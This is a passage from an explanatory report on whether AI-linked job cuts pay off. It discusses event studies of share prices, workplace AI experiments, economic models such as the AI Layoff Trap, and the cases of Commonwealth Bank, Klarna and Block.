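β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual daily return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the announcement. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026), a study of online messages about companies facing shareholder lawsuits, uses 120 trading days and stops ten days before the period of interest. The gap helps keep early rumours out of the estimate. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of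 the abnormal returns over several days.

The correction matters most on days when the whole market moves. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on 20 November 2026. If a company with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero had announced layoffs that morning and its shares had closed 3% lower, its expected return would have been 1.2 × −3.7%, or −4.4%, and its abnormal return +1.4%. A news report would probably have said that investors disliked the layoffs, even though the shares fell by less than expected.

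An event study can't easily separate the effects of two pieces of news released together. *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI* (560 The Answer) reports that Cisco announced just under 4,000 job cuts on the same day as record quarterly revenue. If its shares rose, the revenue alone might explain the rise. Researchers can leave out such cases, but companies often announce cuts alongside their results, so this could remove much of the sample.

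An abnormal return also measures only what surprised investors. If everyone already expects a bank to replace 2,000 clerks with AI, its shares may not move when it does, however much money it saves. There is some evidence that investors anticipated such savings early. Rice and Guerrini cite research by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who found that companies whose workers did the kinds of tasks generative AI could affect earned excess returns of about 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT came out. If some of that return reflected expected savings on labour, share prices would already have included part of the benefit of layoffs announced in 2026.

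### Share prices after AI-linked job cuts

Ma and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh found that the average share-price reaction to AI-linked layoffs was close to zero, and that more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero. Ma has described the sample only as "hundreds" of AI investment and layoff announcements, and has not given the exact average or a margin of error.

As a rough illustration, suppose the sample had 200 layoff announcements and abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The margin of error on the average would be 1.96 × 5 ÷ √200, or about 0.7 points. An average near zero would then rule out a typical gain or loss of several percent, but not one of half a percent.

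Half a percent of a large company's value can be a lot of money. The invented firm in the first section gained $40 million a year from its second year onwards, after paying for its AI. If investors expected that gain to last, they might value it at around $500 million. That is 0.5% of the value of a $100 billion company, and the study could easily miss it.

Ma takes the muted reaction as a sign that the layoffs have significant hidden costs. That could be right, but investors may have already expected the cuts or thought the savings too small to matter. The results are much better evidence that managers can't reliably lift the share price by announcing AI layoffs.

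Goldman Sachs analysts found a worse reaction in 2025. They looked at recent layoffs for which companies gave reassuring reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. The shares fell by an average of 2%, according to Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) instead describes the 2% as a shortfall against the broader market. By that measure, the shares could still have risen, for example by 1% in a market that rose 3%.

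The analysts also found that these companies' capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster than those of others in the same industries, while their profits had grown more slowly. Goldman's explanation is that investors didn't believe the official reasons for the layoffs and saw the cuts as a sign of trouble. This fits the idea of AI washing well.

A fall in the share price after layoffs doesn't show that the layoffs were a bad decision. Suppose a retailer knows that next year's sales will be poor and lays off 5% of its staff. Investors infer from the layoffs that sales will be poor, and the shares drop 2%. The layoffs may still have been worth doing, and without them the shares might have dropped 4% once the sales figures came out.

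### The CNBC figure of 56%

The broadcaster CNBC tracked 23 companies in the S&P 500 that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them (56%) were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, and those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, according to the business newsletter Briefs.co. *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* ("Has AI cost-cutting become box-office poison?"), a 2026 article on the Taiwanese news site TechNews, presents these figures alongside Gartner's survey.

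The 56% is very weak evidence. If each share had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about one time in three.

The 25% average loss leaves out the ten companies whose shares didn't fall. If those ten had gained 30% on average, the average for all 23 would be a loss of only about 1%. Because the companies announced their cuts at different times, the figures also mix short periods with long ones. Salesforce's fall of roughly 32% happened over about eight months, and Nike's fall of about 35% over about four. Many things unrelated to a layoff can affect a company in that time.

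CNBC's figures, as Briefs.co reports them, are also price changes that aren't adjusted for the overall market. This probably made the companies look better than they should have in May, when the market was reaching record highs. Repeating the calculation after November's sell-off will make them look worse than they should.

AI can also hurt a company's shares by threatening what it sells. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) used an event study to measure reactions to news about AI agents over three-day windows. Around one event, on 24 February 2026, shares fell most at the companies whose revenue AI most directly threatened. Trading volume roughly doubled for both technology service vendors and the comparison group, so investor attention alone doesn't explain why some shares fell further.

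Competition from AI could explain some of the worst results after AI-linked layoffs. Briefs.co mentions Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, which laid off 30% of its staff to become an "AI-first" company and whose shares then fell 54%. Customers who used to hire a freelancer to write an advertisement or design a logo can now ask an AI system, so Fiverr's shares might well have fallen just as far without the layoffs.

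### Staff sentiment and productivity

Ma's theory of why AI layoffs might not pay off is similar to Poitevin's. Ma suggests that frightened employees resist the AI tools that were supposed to make them more productive, so the company saves on salaries but loses much of the benefit of its AI.

For their AI Sentiment Tracker, Ma and colleagues analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers anonymously. The project covers more than 3,200 companies, Ma said in an interview in the Miami Herald article *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. Employees were much more negative about AI than about their company in general. Job security drew by far the most critical comments, ahead of poor training, poor leadership on AI and doubts that AI helped. Sentiment about AI fell sharply after a company announced AI-linked layoffs.

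Ma said in the interview that this negative sentiment is hurting productivity. The evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers haven't reported how much sentiment or productivity fell, or whether employees used AI less after a layoff.

A badly run AI project could cause both the bad reviews and the low productivity, even without layoffs. Employees who have to use a tool that doesn't work will complain about it and get less done. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they delivered, compared with 7.2% at companies that focused on delivery.

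The mix of reviewers may also change after a layoff. People who have just lost their jobs have a strong reason to write a review, and many will mention AI if the company blamed it for the cuts. The average comment would become more negative even if the remaining staff felt the same as before.

Employees also worry about AI when there are no layoffs, so avoiding layoffs probably won't prevent all of this anxiety. Glassdoor's analysis, summarized by Axios, found that 53% of comments about AI in 2026 were negative, but only a quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs. Cai reports in *Mixed Signals* that after the release of ChatGPT, affected employers hired less and looked for people with AI skills, while their employees feared for their jobs and gave their chief executives worse ratings.

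Even so, a modest effect on productivity could be expensive. Suppose the invented firm kept 9,000 of its 10,000 employees at a cost of $100,000 each, or $900 million a year. Its net gain from the second year was $40 million. If frightened employees did 4.4% less work, the lost work would roughly cancel that gain, so Ma's theory could hold without a dramatic collapse in morale. If they did only 1% less, the firm would lose $9 million and keep most of the gain.

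A company could test Ma's explanation by using its own records to compare how often employees used AI tools before and after a layoff, both in departments that lost staff and in similar departments that didn't. If use fell only in the departments that lost staff, the explanation would look much stronger.

### What job cuts did to profit before AI

Research on layoffs from before AI gives a useful baseline. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow* describes the results as mixed, but says that layoffs typically don't improve a company's performance, particularly when they are done badly or for the wrong reasons.

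One of the best-known studies is by Cascio, Young and Morris (1997), who examined several thousand changes in employment at S&P 500 companies between 1980 and 1994. They measured shareholders' returns and profit as a share of company assets. Companies that only cut staff did not do significantly better than their industry average, but those that also restructured their assets, for example by selling or closing plants, did.

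In a 2010 review of downsizing research, Datta and colleagues found that share prices fell more often than they rose after layoff announcements, while the evidence on profits was mixed. Ma's average near zero is therefore not unusually bad, and may be slightly better than the historical norm.

Companies that cut staff are often already in trouble, so these older studies, like Gartner's survey, may miss a benefit from the cuts. They therefore don't prove that cuts are useless, but they do suggest that cutting staff alone is unlikely to bring large, reliable gains.

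An AI-linked cut could turn out better than these older ones. When a company laid off a tenth of its accountants in 1990, the remaining staff usually had to do their work or leave it undone. If AI now does that work, the company can keep its output without making the remaining staff work harder. The older results are a better guide to cuts that companies make before their AI is ready, and to cuts that have little to do with AI.

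They may also be a decent guide to repositioning. The successful companies in the study by Cascio, Young and Morris changed their assets as well as their headcount, somewhat as a software company does when it closes an old product line to pay for AI. The comparison is loose, since many of those companies were selling assets and today's technology companies are buying them on an enormous scale.

The effects on staff can also last beyond the period most surveys cover. Glassdoor found that words related to anxiety appeared 67% more often in reviews during the first year after a layoff than before it, and 90% more often in the second year. These figures cover layoffs in general, so some of the fall in sentiment that Ma found may be due to the effect of any layoff on the remaining staff. A company could also judge its job cuts a success after twelve months, when it has recorded the savings but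 employees' anxiety is still rising.

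## Experiments and economic models of how AI savings become profit

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than company accounts can, because researchers give an AI tool to some workers and compare them with others who don't have it. These experiments mostly find that AI helps people get more done. A company profits from that only if the extra work brings in money or the company can manage with a smaller payroll, and the experiments rarely measure whether either happens.

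### What the workplace experiments measured

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer support agents while a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. The researchers compared agents who already had it with agents still waiting for it, and found that it raised issues resolved per hour by about 15%.

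*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) gives slightly different results for the study, 14% on average and 34% for novices. Nate Suda of Gartner gave the same two numbers as the range of productivity gains in customer service. Suda's range may therefore come from this one company, with the average gain at the low end and the gain for novices at the high end.

The researchers measured the agents' work, not staffing or profit. If a support centre with 300 agents received the same number of chats as before, a 15% productivity gain would let about 261 agents handle them, but the study doesn't show whether a centre could run with 39 fewer people.

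Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined data from three randomized experiments on almost 5,000 software developers. Developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%), where a task was a batch of code submitted for review. More batches don't necessarily mean more features that customers will pay for, and the researchers didn't measure staffing or profit.

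Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a much smaller experiment. Sixteen experienced developers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed that AI had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the misjudgement is a problem for any ROI figure based on employees' estimates of the time they saved.

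Some experiments suggest that AI can stand in for a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. The experiment measured the quality of proposals from a one-day workshop, so it doesn't show whether half the staff could handle a year of product launches.

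Two experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested AI in customer service. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an AI assistant improved how staff dealt with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems. It also disrupted the work of the best performers. These results measure service, but they suggest limited savings, because customers whose problems aren't resolved will probably write again.

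In the other experiment, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an AI agent handled chats itself. Alibaba randomly selected 647 workers for the trial in August 2024 and gave the agent to the treatment group for 17 days. Those workers supervised the agent's chats and handled the rest themselves. Alibaba paid them for the chats it considered suitable for AI whether or not the agent handled them, so the agent could raise the number of chats per worker without lowering the pay per chat. To save money on labour, Alibaba would have had to change the pay scheme or employ fewer people, and 17 days is too short to see the effect of either on profit.

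Training and working methods, which Gartner recommends as "people amplification", have also had mixed results. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches with 388 employees of a large retailer, who all had the same AI tool. Employees who had to follow a fixed procedure for using it in pairs produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality, than those who used it as they liked. Others learned to treat the AI as a thought partner, and the best of their documents were better. The results suggest that a company can spend money on a working method that makes AI less useful. However, the researchers measured documents rather than staffing or profit, and they work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

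Most of these experiments compared workers within a company, but profit depends on the whole company. To measure AI's effect on profit directly, researchers would have to randomly assign AI to whole companies, or at least to branches that keep their own accounts.

### From saved minutes to saved money

At a company with 1,000 office staff, the five hours per person per week that Gartner reported would add up to 5,000 hours, the weekly hours of 125 full-time employees. At $100,000 per job, that looks like a saving of $12.5 million a year. The table uses invented deductions to show how that sum could shrink.

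| | Hours per week | Equivalent jobs | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each employee saves five hours | 5,000 | 125 | $12.5m |
| After one hour each to check AI output | 4,000 | 100 | $10m |
| After half of the remaining time goes to low-value work | 2,000 | 50 | $5m |
| Jobs that teams of ten can cut without reorganizing | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The last row is zero because the time is spread across teams. Each team of ten has 20 useful hours left over, which is half a job and not enough to cut a position. The company could merge teams and cut up to 50 jobs, or it could use the time for something customers will pay for.

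Better AI could change this quickly. If an agent takes over one employee's entire job, the company doesn't need to combine the time saved by ten different people.

Bottlenecks can waste saved time too. Suppose a software change takes ten working days, two for writing the code and eight for review, testing and approval. If AI halves the writing time, the change still takes nine days. If the developers spend the saved day writing more code, the queue for review gets longer. Gartner notes that marketing teams have done well with AI because they redesigned their processes around it, while legal and HR teams have lagged because of slower adoption and worries about risk. It also found that teams gained no more from AI than other teams did from other technologies.

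The best evidence on where saved time goes comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accounting, software development and teaching.

Among the chatbot users, 85% spent saved time on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Gartner's claim that most saved time goes to work of little value could still be right, since "other tasks" might include answering more internal email. But saved time can also go to valuable work that doesn't lower payroll, such as a teacher helping a struggling pupil.

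AI had also created new work. Checking the quality of AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into the workplace made up another 26%. Some of this work fell to people who didn't use AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI. A company that calculates its ROI from the time its AI users save would miss this extra work.

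To check whether AI had changed employment or pay, Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years later, they found no difference in employment, total wages, hiring or departures, even where employers also provided their own chatbot and training. Average effects on earnings and hours were very unlikely to exceed 2%. In workplaces that offered encouragement, a chatbot and training, 19% of workers said they were saving more than an hour a day, so large time savings for some workers had not yet lowered payrolls.

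The study also found that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported for the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots weren't responsible for the decline. The comparison could miss any employers who held back on hiring in anticipation of AI before they used it much.

These results cover staffing but not profit, because the Danish data on company finances ended in 2022. The workplaces may have produced more with the same staff. They also used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what companies can save with today's agents.

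### The productivity J-curve

A company may have to spend a lot on reorganization before AI saves it anything. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) described how companies that adopt a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computers, also have to invest in data, training and new ways of working. As a result, productivity at first seems to stagnate or fall, then rises, so a graph of it looks like the letter J.

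Part of the early fall comes from the way companies keep accounts. A company that builds a warehouse records it as an asset, but when employees spend six months cleaning up customer records and redesigning a process, the accounts mostly show their wages. The company has built something useful, but by the usual measures its staff have produced less. Later, when the new process raises output, measured productivity growth is too high because the measures leave out the earlier investment.

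A hypothetical company with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue adopts AI. Ten employees spend the first year preparing data and training colleagues, so the company loses $2 million in sales. It also pays $1 million a year for AI, which brings in an extra $3 million in each of the next two years. After the first year, the company has $3 million in costs and no gains, an ROI of −100%. After three years, it has gained $6 million for $5 million in costs, an ROI of 20%.

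Some of the companies with modest or negative returns in Gartner's survey may have been at the bottom of the curve. Humlum and Vestergaard think the large amount of integration work in Danish workplaces could mean that some of them were at the bottom too.

Managers can use the J-curve to excuse any failure, because a project that will pay off in year three and one that never will can both have an ROI of −100% after a year. Managers who cite the J-curve should be able to name what they have built, such as a process that now takes two days instead of five.

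Job cuts can also make the early part of the curve misleading. A company that lays off the ten employees instead of having them prepare its data saves their wages in the first year, so its ROI looks better than its rival's. It may do worse in the third year if nobody prepared the data. But if the AI system needs little preparation, which is becoming more common, the company that cut early may stay ahead.

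### The AI Layoff Trap

A company's return can also depend on other companies' job cuts. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models what happens when all companies cut jobs at once. Laid-off workers spend less, so a company that replaces its staff reduces sales for itself and other companies. In the model, companies understand this and still replace too many workers.

The model has one sector, one period and N identical firms. Each firm starts with L jobs. Its assumptions are simple:

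- AI does a job as well as a worker does, for less money. The saving per job is s, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- Workers spend part of their wages on the sector's products. Those who lose their jobs recover only part of their income elsewhere. The sector loses ℓ in sales for each job that a firm automates.
- Each further job is harder to automate than the last. The number k measures how quickly this integration cost rises.
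- The firms produce the same amount whether they use people or AI, and they share the sector's sales equally.

Write α for the share of its jobs that a firm automates, and ᾱ for the average share across all firms. The firm's profit is then:

profit = profit without AI + L × (s × α − ℓ × ᾱ − ½ × k × α²)

The first term in the brackets is the labour saving, which the firm keeps in full. The second is the loss of sales, which depends on what the average firm does. When a firm automates one more job, the sector loses ℓ in sales, but the firm loses only its share, ℓ ÷ N. The last term is the integration cost.

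A firm that looks after its own profit will automate until the cost of integrating the next job equals the saving minus the firm's share of the lost sales. If all the firms could decide together, they would subtract the whole loss:

each firm's own choice: α = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

best choice for all firms together: α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

The difference between the two, ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) ÷ k, is the excess automation.

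#### A numerical case

This example uses parameters from one of the paper's illustrations. The wage is $100,000, and each of seven firms has 1,000 jobs. AI costs $30,000 per job, so s is $70,000. A worker who loses a job recovers 30% of the wage and so has $70,000 less income. Workers spend half of their income in the sector, so ℓ is $35,000. The integration cost rises from zero for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest.

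Each firm bears a seventh of the lost sales, or $5,000 per automated job. It therefore automates every job that costs less than $65,000 to integrate, or 65% of jobs. The firms would do best as a group if they stopped at $35,000, or 35% of jobs. The table shows one firm's annual profit compared with its profit without AI.

| | The firm automates 35% | The firm automates 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Its six rivals automate 35% | +$6.1m | +$10.6m |
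| Its six rivals automate 65% | −$2.9m | +$1.6m |

The firm earns $4.5 million more by automating 65% than by stopping at 35%, whatever its rivals do. So all seven firms automate 65%, and each gains $1.6 million. If they had all stopped at 35%, each would have gained $6.1 million. An agreement to stop there wouldn't last, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

The firms in this example are slightly better off than they would be without AI, but firms can end up worse off when AI is only a little cheaper than people. If AI cost $80,000 per job, each firm would save $20,000 on each job it automated, bear $5,000 of the lost sales and automate 15% of its jobs. But the sector would lose $35,000 for every $20,000 saved, and each firm's profit would be about $3.4 million lower than without AI.

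The firms' AI projects would look successful in the main example. At 65% automation, a firm saves $65 million in wages and spends $19.5 million on AI and about $21.1 million on integration, an ROI of 60%. The calculation leaves out the lost sales, about $22.8 million per firm, because no manager would count sales lost to layoffs at other companies as a cost of an AI project.

#### Competitors and better AI

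A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and so automates 35% of its jobs, with no excess. The share rises to 52.5% with two firms and 65% with seven, and it approaches 70% as the number of firms grows, so most of the excess comes with the first few competitors. The model implies that excess automation is worst in sectors with many similar firms, such as customer support, and mildest where one company dominates.

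Better AI increases the excess automation. If AI also produces more per job than a worker, a firm can take customers from its rivals by automating faster. But its rivals do the same, so market shares don't change. Falling wages make automation less attractive, which reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes other firms, or $30,000 in the example. In their March 2026 abstract, they assert that only such a tax can solve the problem. That claim is too strong even for their own model, in which the excess disappears if displaced workers find jobs that pay as well as their old ones. The version of the abstract in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* leaves out "only".

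### New jobs, cheaper goods and demand from elsewhere

#### New jobs

The size of the trap depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If workers recovered 90% instead of 30%, the excess in the example would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 4. If they found better-paid jobs, the firms would automate too little, because each would ignore the extra sales it created for the others.

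Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that technology has often led to better jobs eventually, but argue that workers who lost their jobs in past upheavals suffered large and lasting losses of income. Both points can be true, since the people who get the new jobs may not be the ones who lost the old ones. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models workers' long-run share of national income, which settles at about 40% if automation creates no new kinds of work and at about 60% if new tasks largely offset the automated ones.

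#### Cheaper goods and the Jevons paradox

Automation can also lower prices. In the trap model, lower prices don't raise the firms' total revenue, because spending in the sector depends mainly on wages. The paper acknowledges that people would get more for each dollar and that its measure of welfare leaves this out.

Spending in real sectors can rise when their prices fall, and Torsten Slok of Apollo thinks AI will have this effect. His argument builds on the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using in many more places. In Apollo's *The Jevons Employment Effect from AI* (2026), Slok argues that cheaper legal, consulting and financial services will similarly increase the number of firms and the number of people they employ.

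Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts a month at ten hours each, or 1,000 hours of work. AI cuts the time to five hours per contract, and the firm halves its price. If clients order 250 contracts a month, the firm needs 1,250 hours and has to hire, but if they order 150, it needs only 750. The firm's lawyers have more work only if the number of contracts more than doubles.

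*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) found a similar result in a simulated labour market where AI systems compete with people for jobs. AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when demand barely responded to lower prices, but almost nothing when demand responded strongly.

There are historical examples on both sides. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, points out that cash machines didn't increase the number of bank tellers in the long run. Accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. In support of Slok's view, the investment firm Vanguard found in 2025 that employment and real wages had grown faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market.

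Slok's own evidence is weaker. The Apollo note's chart of a growing market for professional work is labelled an illustration, and its other two charts show youth unemployment and the number of new businesses, which have many causes. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) gives better support for the paradox, but for demand for AI rather than for workers. The price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, has fallen more than 90% since 2023, yet total spending on language models has roughly doubled since late 2025 because companies responded by running more agents. This could mean more or less work for people, depending on what the agents do, but a company shouldn't expect its AI bill to fall just because the price of AI does.

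Getting more work done doesn't necessarily raise profit. If every law firm can draft a contract in half the time, competition will push the price down and clients will get most of the benefit. A firm keeps the saving for longer if its rivals are slow to adopt AI or if clients have other reasons to stay.

#### Demand from elsewhere

Many companies sell little to the kind of workers they lay off. If displaced workers spent 5% of their income in the sector instead of half, the excess automation in the example would fall to 3 percentage points. A company that exports machine tools is unlikely to lose many orders because of its own layoffs.

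However, other businesses still lose the workers' spending. A laid-off engineer at the machine-tool company eats out less, so restaurants sell less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model therefore understates the problem.

Owners and shareholders also spend some of the money that automation earns them. By the paper's formula, if they spent half of their profits in the sector, each firm would automate about 61% of its jobs instead of 65%. The joint optimum would still be 35%.

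*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) combines lost demand with the idea that people can make AI more valuable. In the model, a firm that keeps its full team earns more from each additional customer, for instance because it can tailor the service, while an automated firm has a smaller payroll. Suppose the full team costs $1 million and automation halves that. Before payroll, the firm earns 50 cents per dollar of local demand with its full team and 30 cents if it automates. When demand is $3 million, the firm makes a profit of $500,000 with its full team and $400,000 if it automates. When demand falls to $2 million, it breaks even with its full team and makes $100,000 if it automates.

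It is more profitable for a firm to do what most other firms do, because demand stays high if they keep their staff and falls if they automate. Banerjee and Wang found that both outcomes can persist even when wages adjust. They treat the layoff trap, in which a firm does better to automate whatever the others do, as one case of their model. That case becomes more likely as AI gets better at working alone.

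### What the models predict for a comparison between companies

The models would lead us to expect different results from a comparison like Gartner's.

| | Companies that replace staff, compared with similar companies that keep them |
|---|---|
| Scattered time savings | Higher returns only where the company has reorganized the work |
| Productivity J-curve | Possibly higher returns at first, and lower ones later if the cuts prevented investment |
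| AI Layoff Trap | Higher profit, although all companies would earn more if all held back |
| Reverse big push | Lower profit when demand is strong, higher profit when it is weak |
| Jevons paradox | Lower profit if cheaper services bring in many new customers and the company is short of staff to serve them |

The nearly equal rates in Gartner's survey are compatible with most of these, especially if the survey pooled companies at different stages and in different markets. They fit well with scattered time savings, since many companies could cut jobs without having reorganized any work around AI.

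They can't test the trap's central claim, which is about all firms together. In the seven-firm example, if six firms automate 65% of their jobs and one stops at 35%, the six each earn $3.1 million more than they would without AI, and the seventh earns $2.9 million less. In a survey of their profits, replacing more staff would appear to add $6 million. But the layoffs have also cost all seven about $21 million in sales, and that loss cancels out when we compare the firms with each other.

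A survey could test only the other half of the argument, that a single firm gains by replacing staff. If replacement saved companies nothing, they would have no reason to compete to do it. Gartner's result is weak evidence even on that point, because most of the companies that cut jobs probably weren't replacing people with AI.

To detect the trap, researchers would have to compare whole sectors or regions over time, looking for those where many competing firms replaced staff quickly and their profits then fell, even though AI had lowered their costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They acknowledge that layoffs caused by AI had not yet become large enough for the effect to be visible.

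## Companies that cut jobs and what followed

Unlike surveys and economic models, company results can show what happened after a particular job cut. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a job cut within weeks. The payments companies Klarna and Block grew while employing far fewer people.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI "voice bot" would take some calls to its enquiries line. A spokesman told Cyber Daily that automating simple queries would let staff focus on complex ones. The 45 jobs were half of a round of 90 job cuts, according to the Cootamundra Herald.

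The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls rose instead (The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025)). According to the Finance Sector Union, managers offered staff overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union said the bank refused to be open about call volumes, and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant. It apologized to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

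The bank offered the 45 workers their current roles, so many of them probably hadn't left yet. This makes the reversal closer to a cancelled layoff than a rehiring. The bank saved little or nothing on these jobs, but it avoided recruiting and training replacements.

The bank may have forecast demand badly, though people often blame the bot. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, staff would still have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. The union said managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. Outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the AI caused without knowing how many calls it resolved.

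The plan would look doubtful even if the forecast had been right. The 2,000 calls a week come to about nine per working day for each of the 45 people. Most call centre staff handle far more than that, so the bank was probably counting on other savings too.

### Klarna

The Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna cut its headcount from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. It did this by freezing hiring and using AI to cover for people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. Customer Experience Dive reports that it also laid off some workers.

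In February 2024, Klarna said that its customer service chatbot, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 agents. That number, the one most often associated with Klarna, is not a count of layoffs. Klarna outsources customer service (Fortune, 2024), so many of the people who would otherwise have done the work were probably not its employees. As the company grew, the chatbot may also have done work that would have required additional agents.

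The figure of 700 was an estimate of what Klarna's chatbot could do, but writers have since repeated it as a count of people who lost their jobs. Zepeda (2026), in *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say*, wrote that Klarna "cut 700 customer service roles", saw quality decline and started hiring again.

In 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again, as Bussewitz (2026) reported in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*. But it didn't rebuild its old customer service operation. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to recruit agents from among Klarna's own customers, who would log in when demand was high. They would provide a "VIP" service while AI answered the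 easy questions.

The chatbot's workload also kept growing. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it could do the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million. That is about $70,000 per agent, which is plausible for a year's work, but it isn't clear what period the savings cover or whether they account for the cost of the AI.

By early 2025, Klarna's customer service costs per transaction had fallen 40% in two years, and the company said customer satisfaction had held up (Finextra). That claim is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's admission, unless the average hid bad experiences among customers with difficult problems. Klarna had record revenue of $903 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to CXM (2025). Villpress reports that revenue had risen 108% since the same quarter of 2022, while operating expenses had risen 2%.

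Klarna's payroll fell much less than its headcount, because average pay rose by nearly 60% over this period. With 53% of the staff remaining and earning almost 160% of the old average, total pay would have fallen by only about 16%. Part of the rise in average pay probably came from a change in the mix of staff, since the share working in technology grew from 36% to 52%.

Klarna is therefore a poor example of a company that regretted replacing people with AI and reversed the decision. It seems to have pushed automation too far in one department, corrected that, and kept most of the savings. But its revenue doubled for many reasons, and the accounts don't show how much it would have earned with a larger staff.

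### Block

Block owns Cash App, a consumer finance app, and Square, which processes payments for shops. On 26 February 2026, it announced it would cut more than 4,000 jobs from a workforce of over 10,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the business was strong and that AI tools allowed a much smaller team to do more.

The main tool was Goose, an AI agent that Block had built and used internally for about 18 months. It can draft emails and automate workflows. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that AI tools had helped engineers release code faster. For example, she said, building a model to judge lending risk used to take a full quarter and now took a fraction of that time.

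Block also had reasons to cut jobs that were largely unrelated to AI. It employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. Some of the 4,000 jobs might therefore have been cut even without AI.

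Block's share price jumped after it announced the layoffs, whereas Ma and colleagues found that the average reaction to AI-linked layoffs was close to zero. Block raised its 2026 forecast at the same time, so the layoffs may not explain the whole jump.

#### Results since the cuts

Block's adjusted operating income, its preferred measure of profit, has risen quickly. Unlike net income, this measure leaves out items such as severance and legal settlements.

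| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.91bn | $3.17bn | $3.24bn |
| Growth in gross profit from a year earlier | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| Adjusted operating income | $728m | $864m | $923m |
| Growth in adjusted operating income from a year earlier | 56% | 57% | 92% |
| Net income | −$309m | $89m | $566m |

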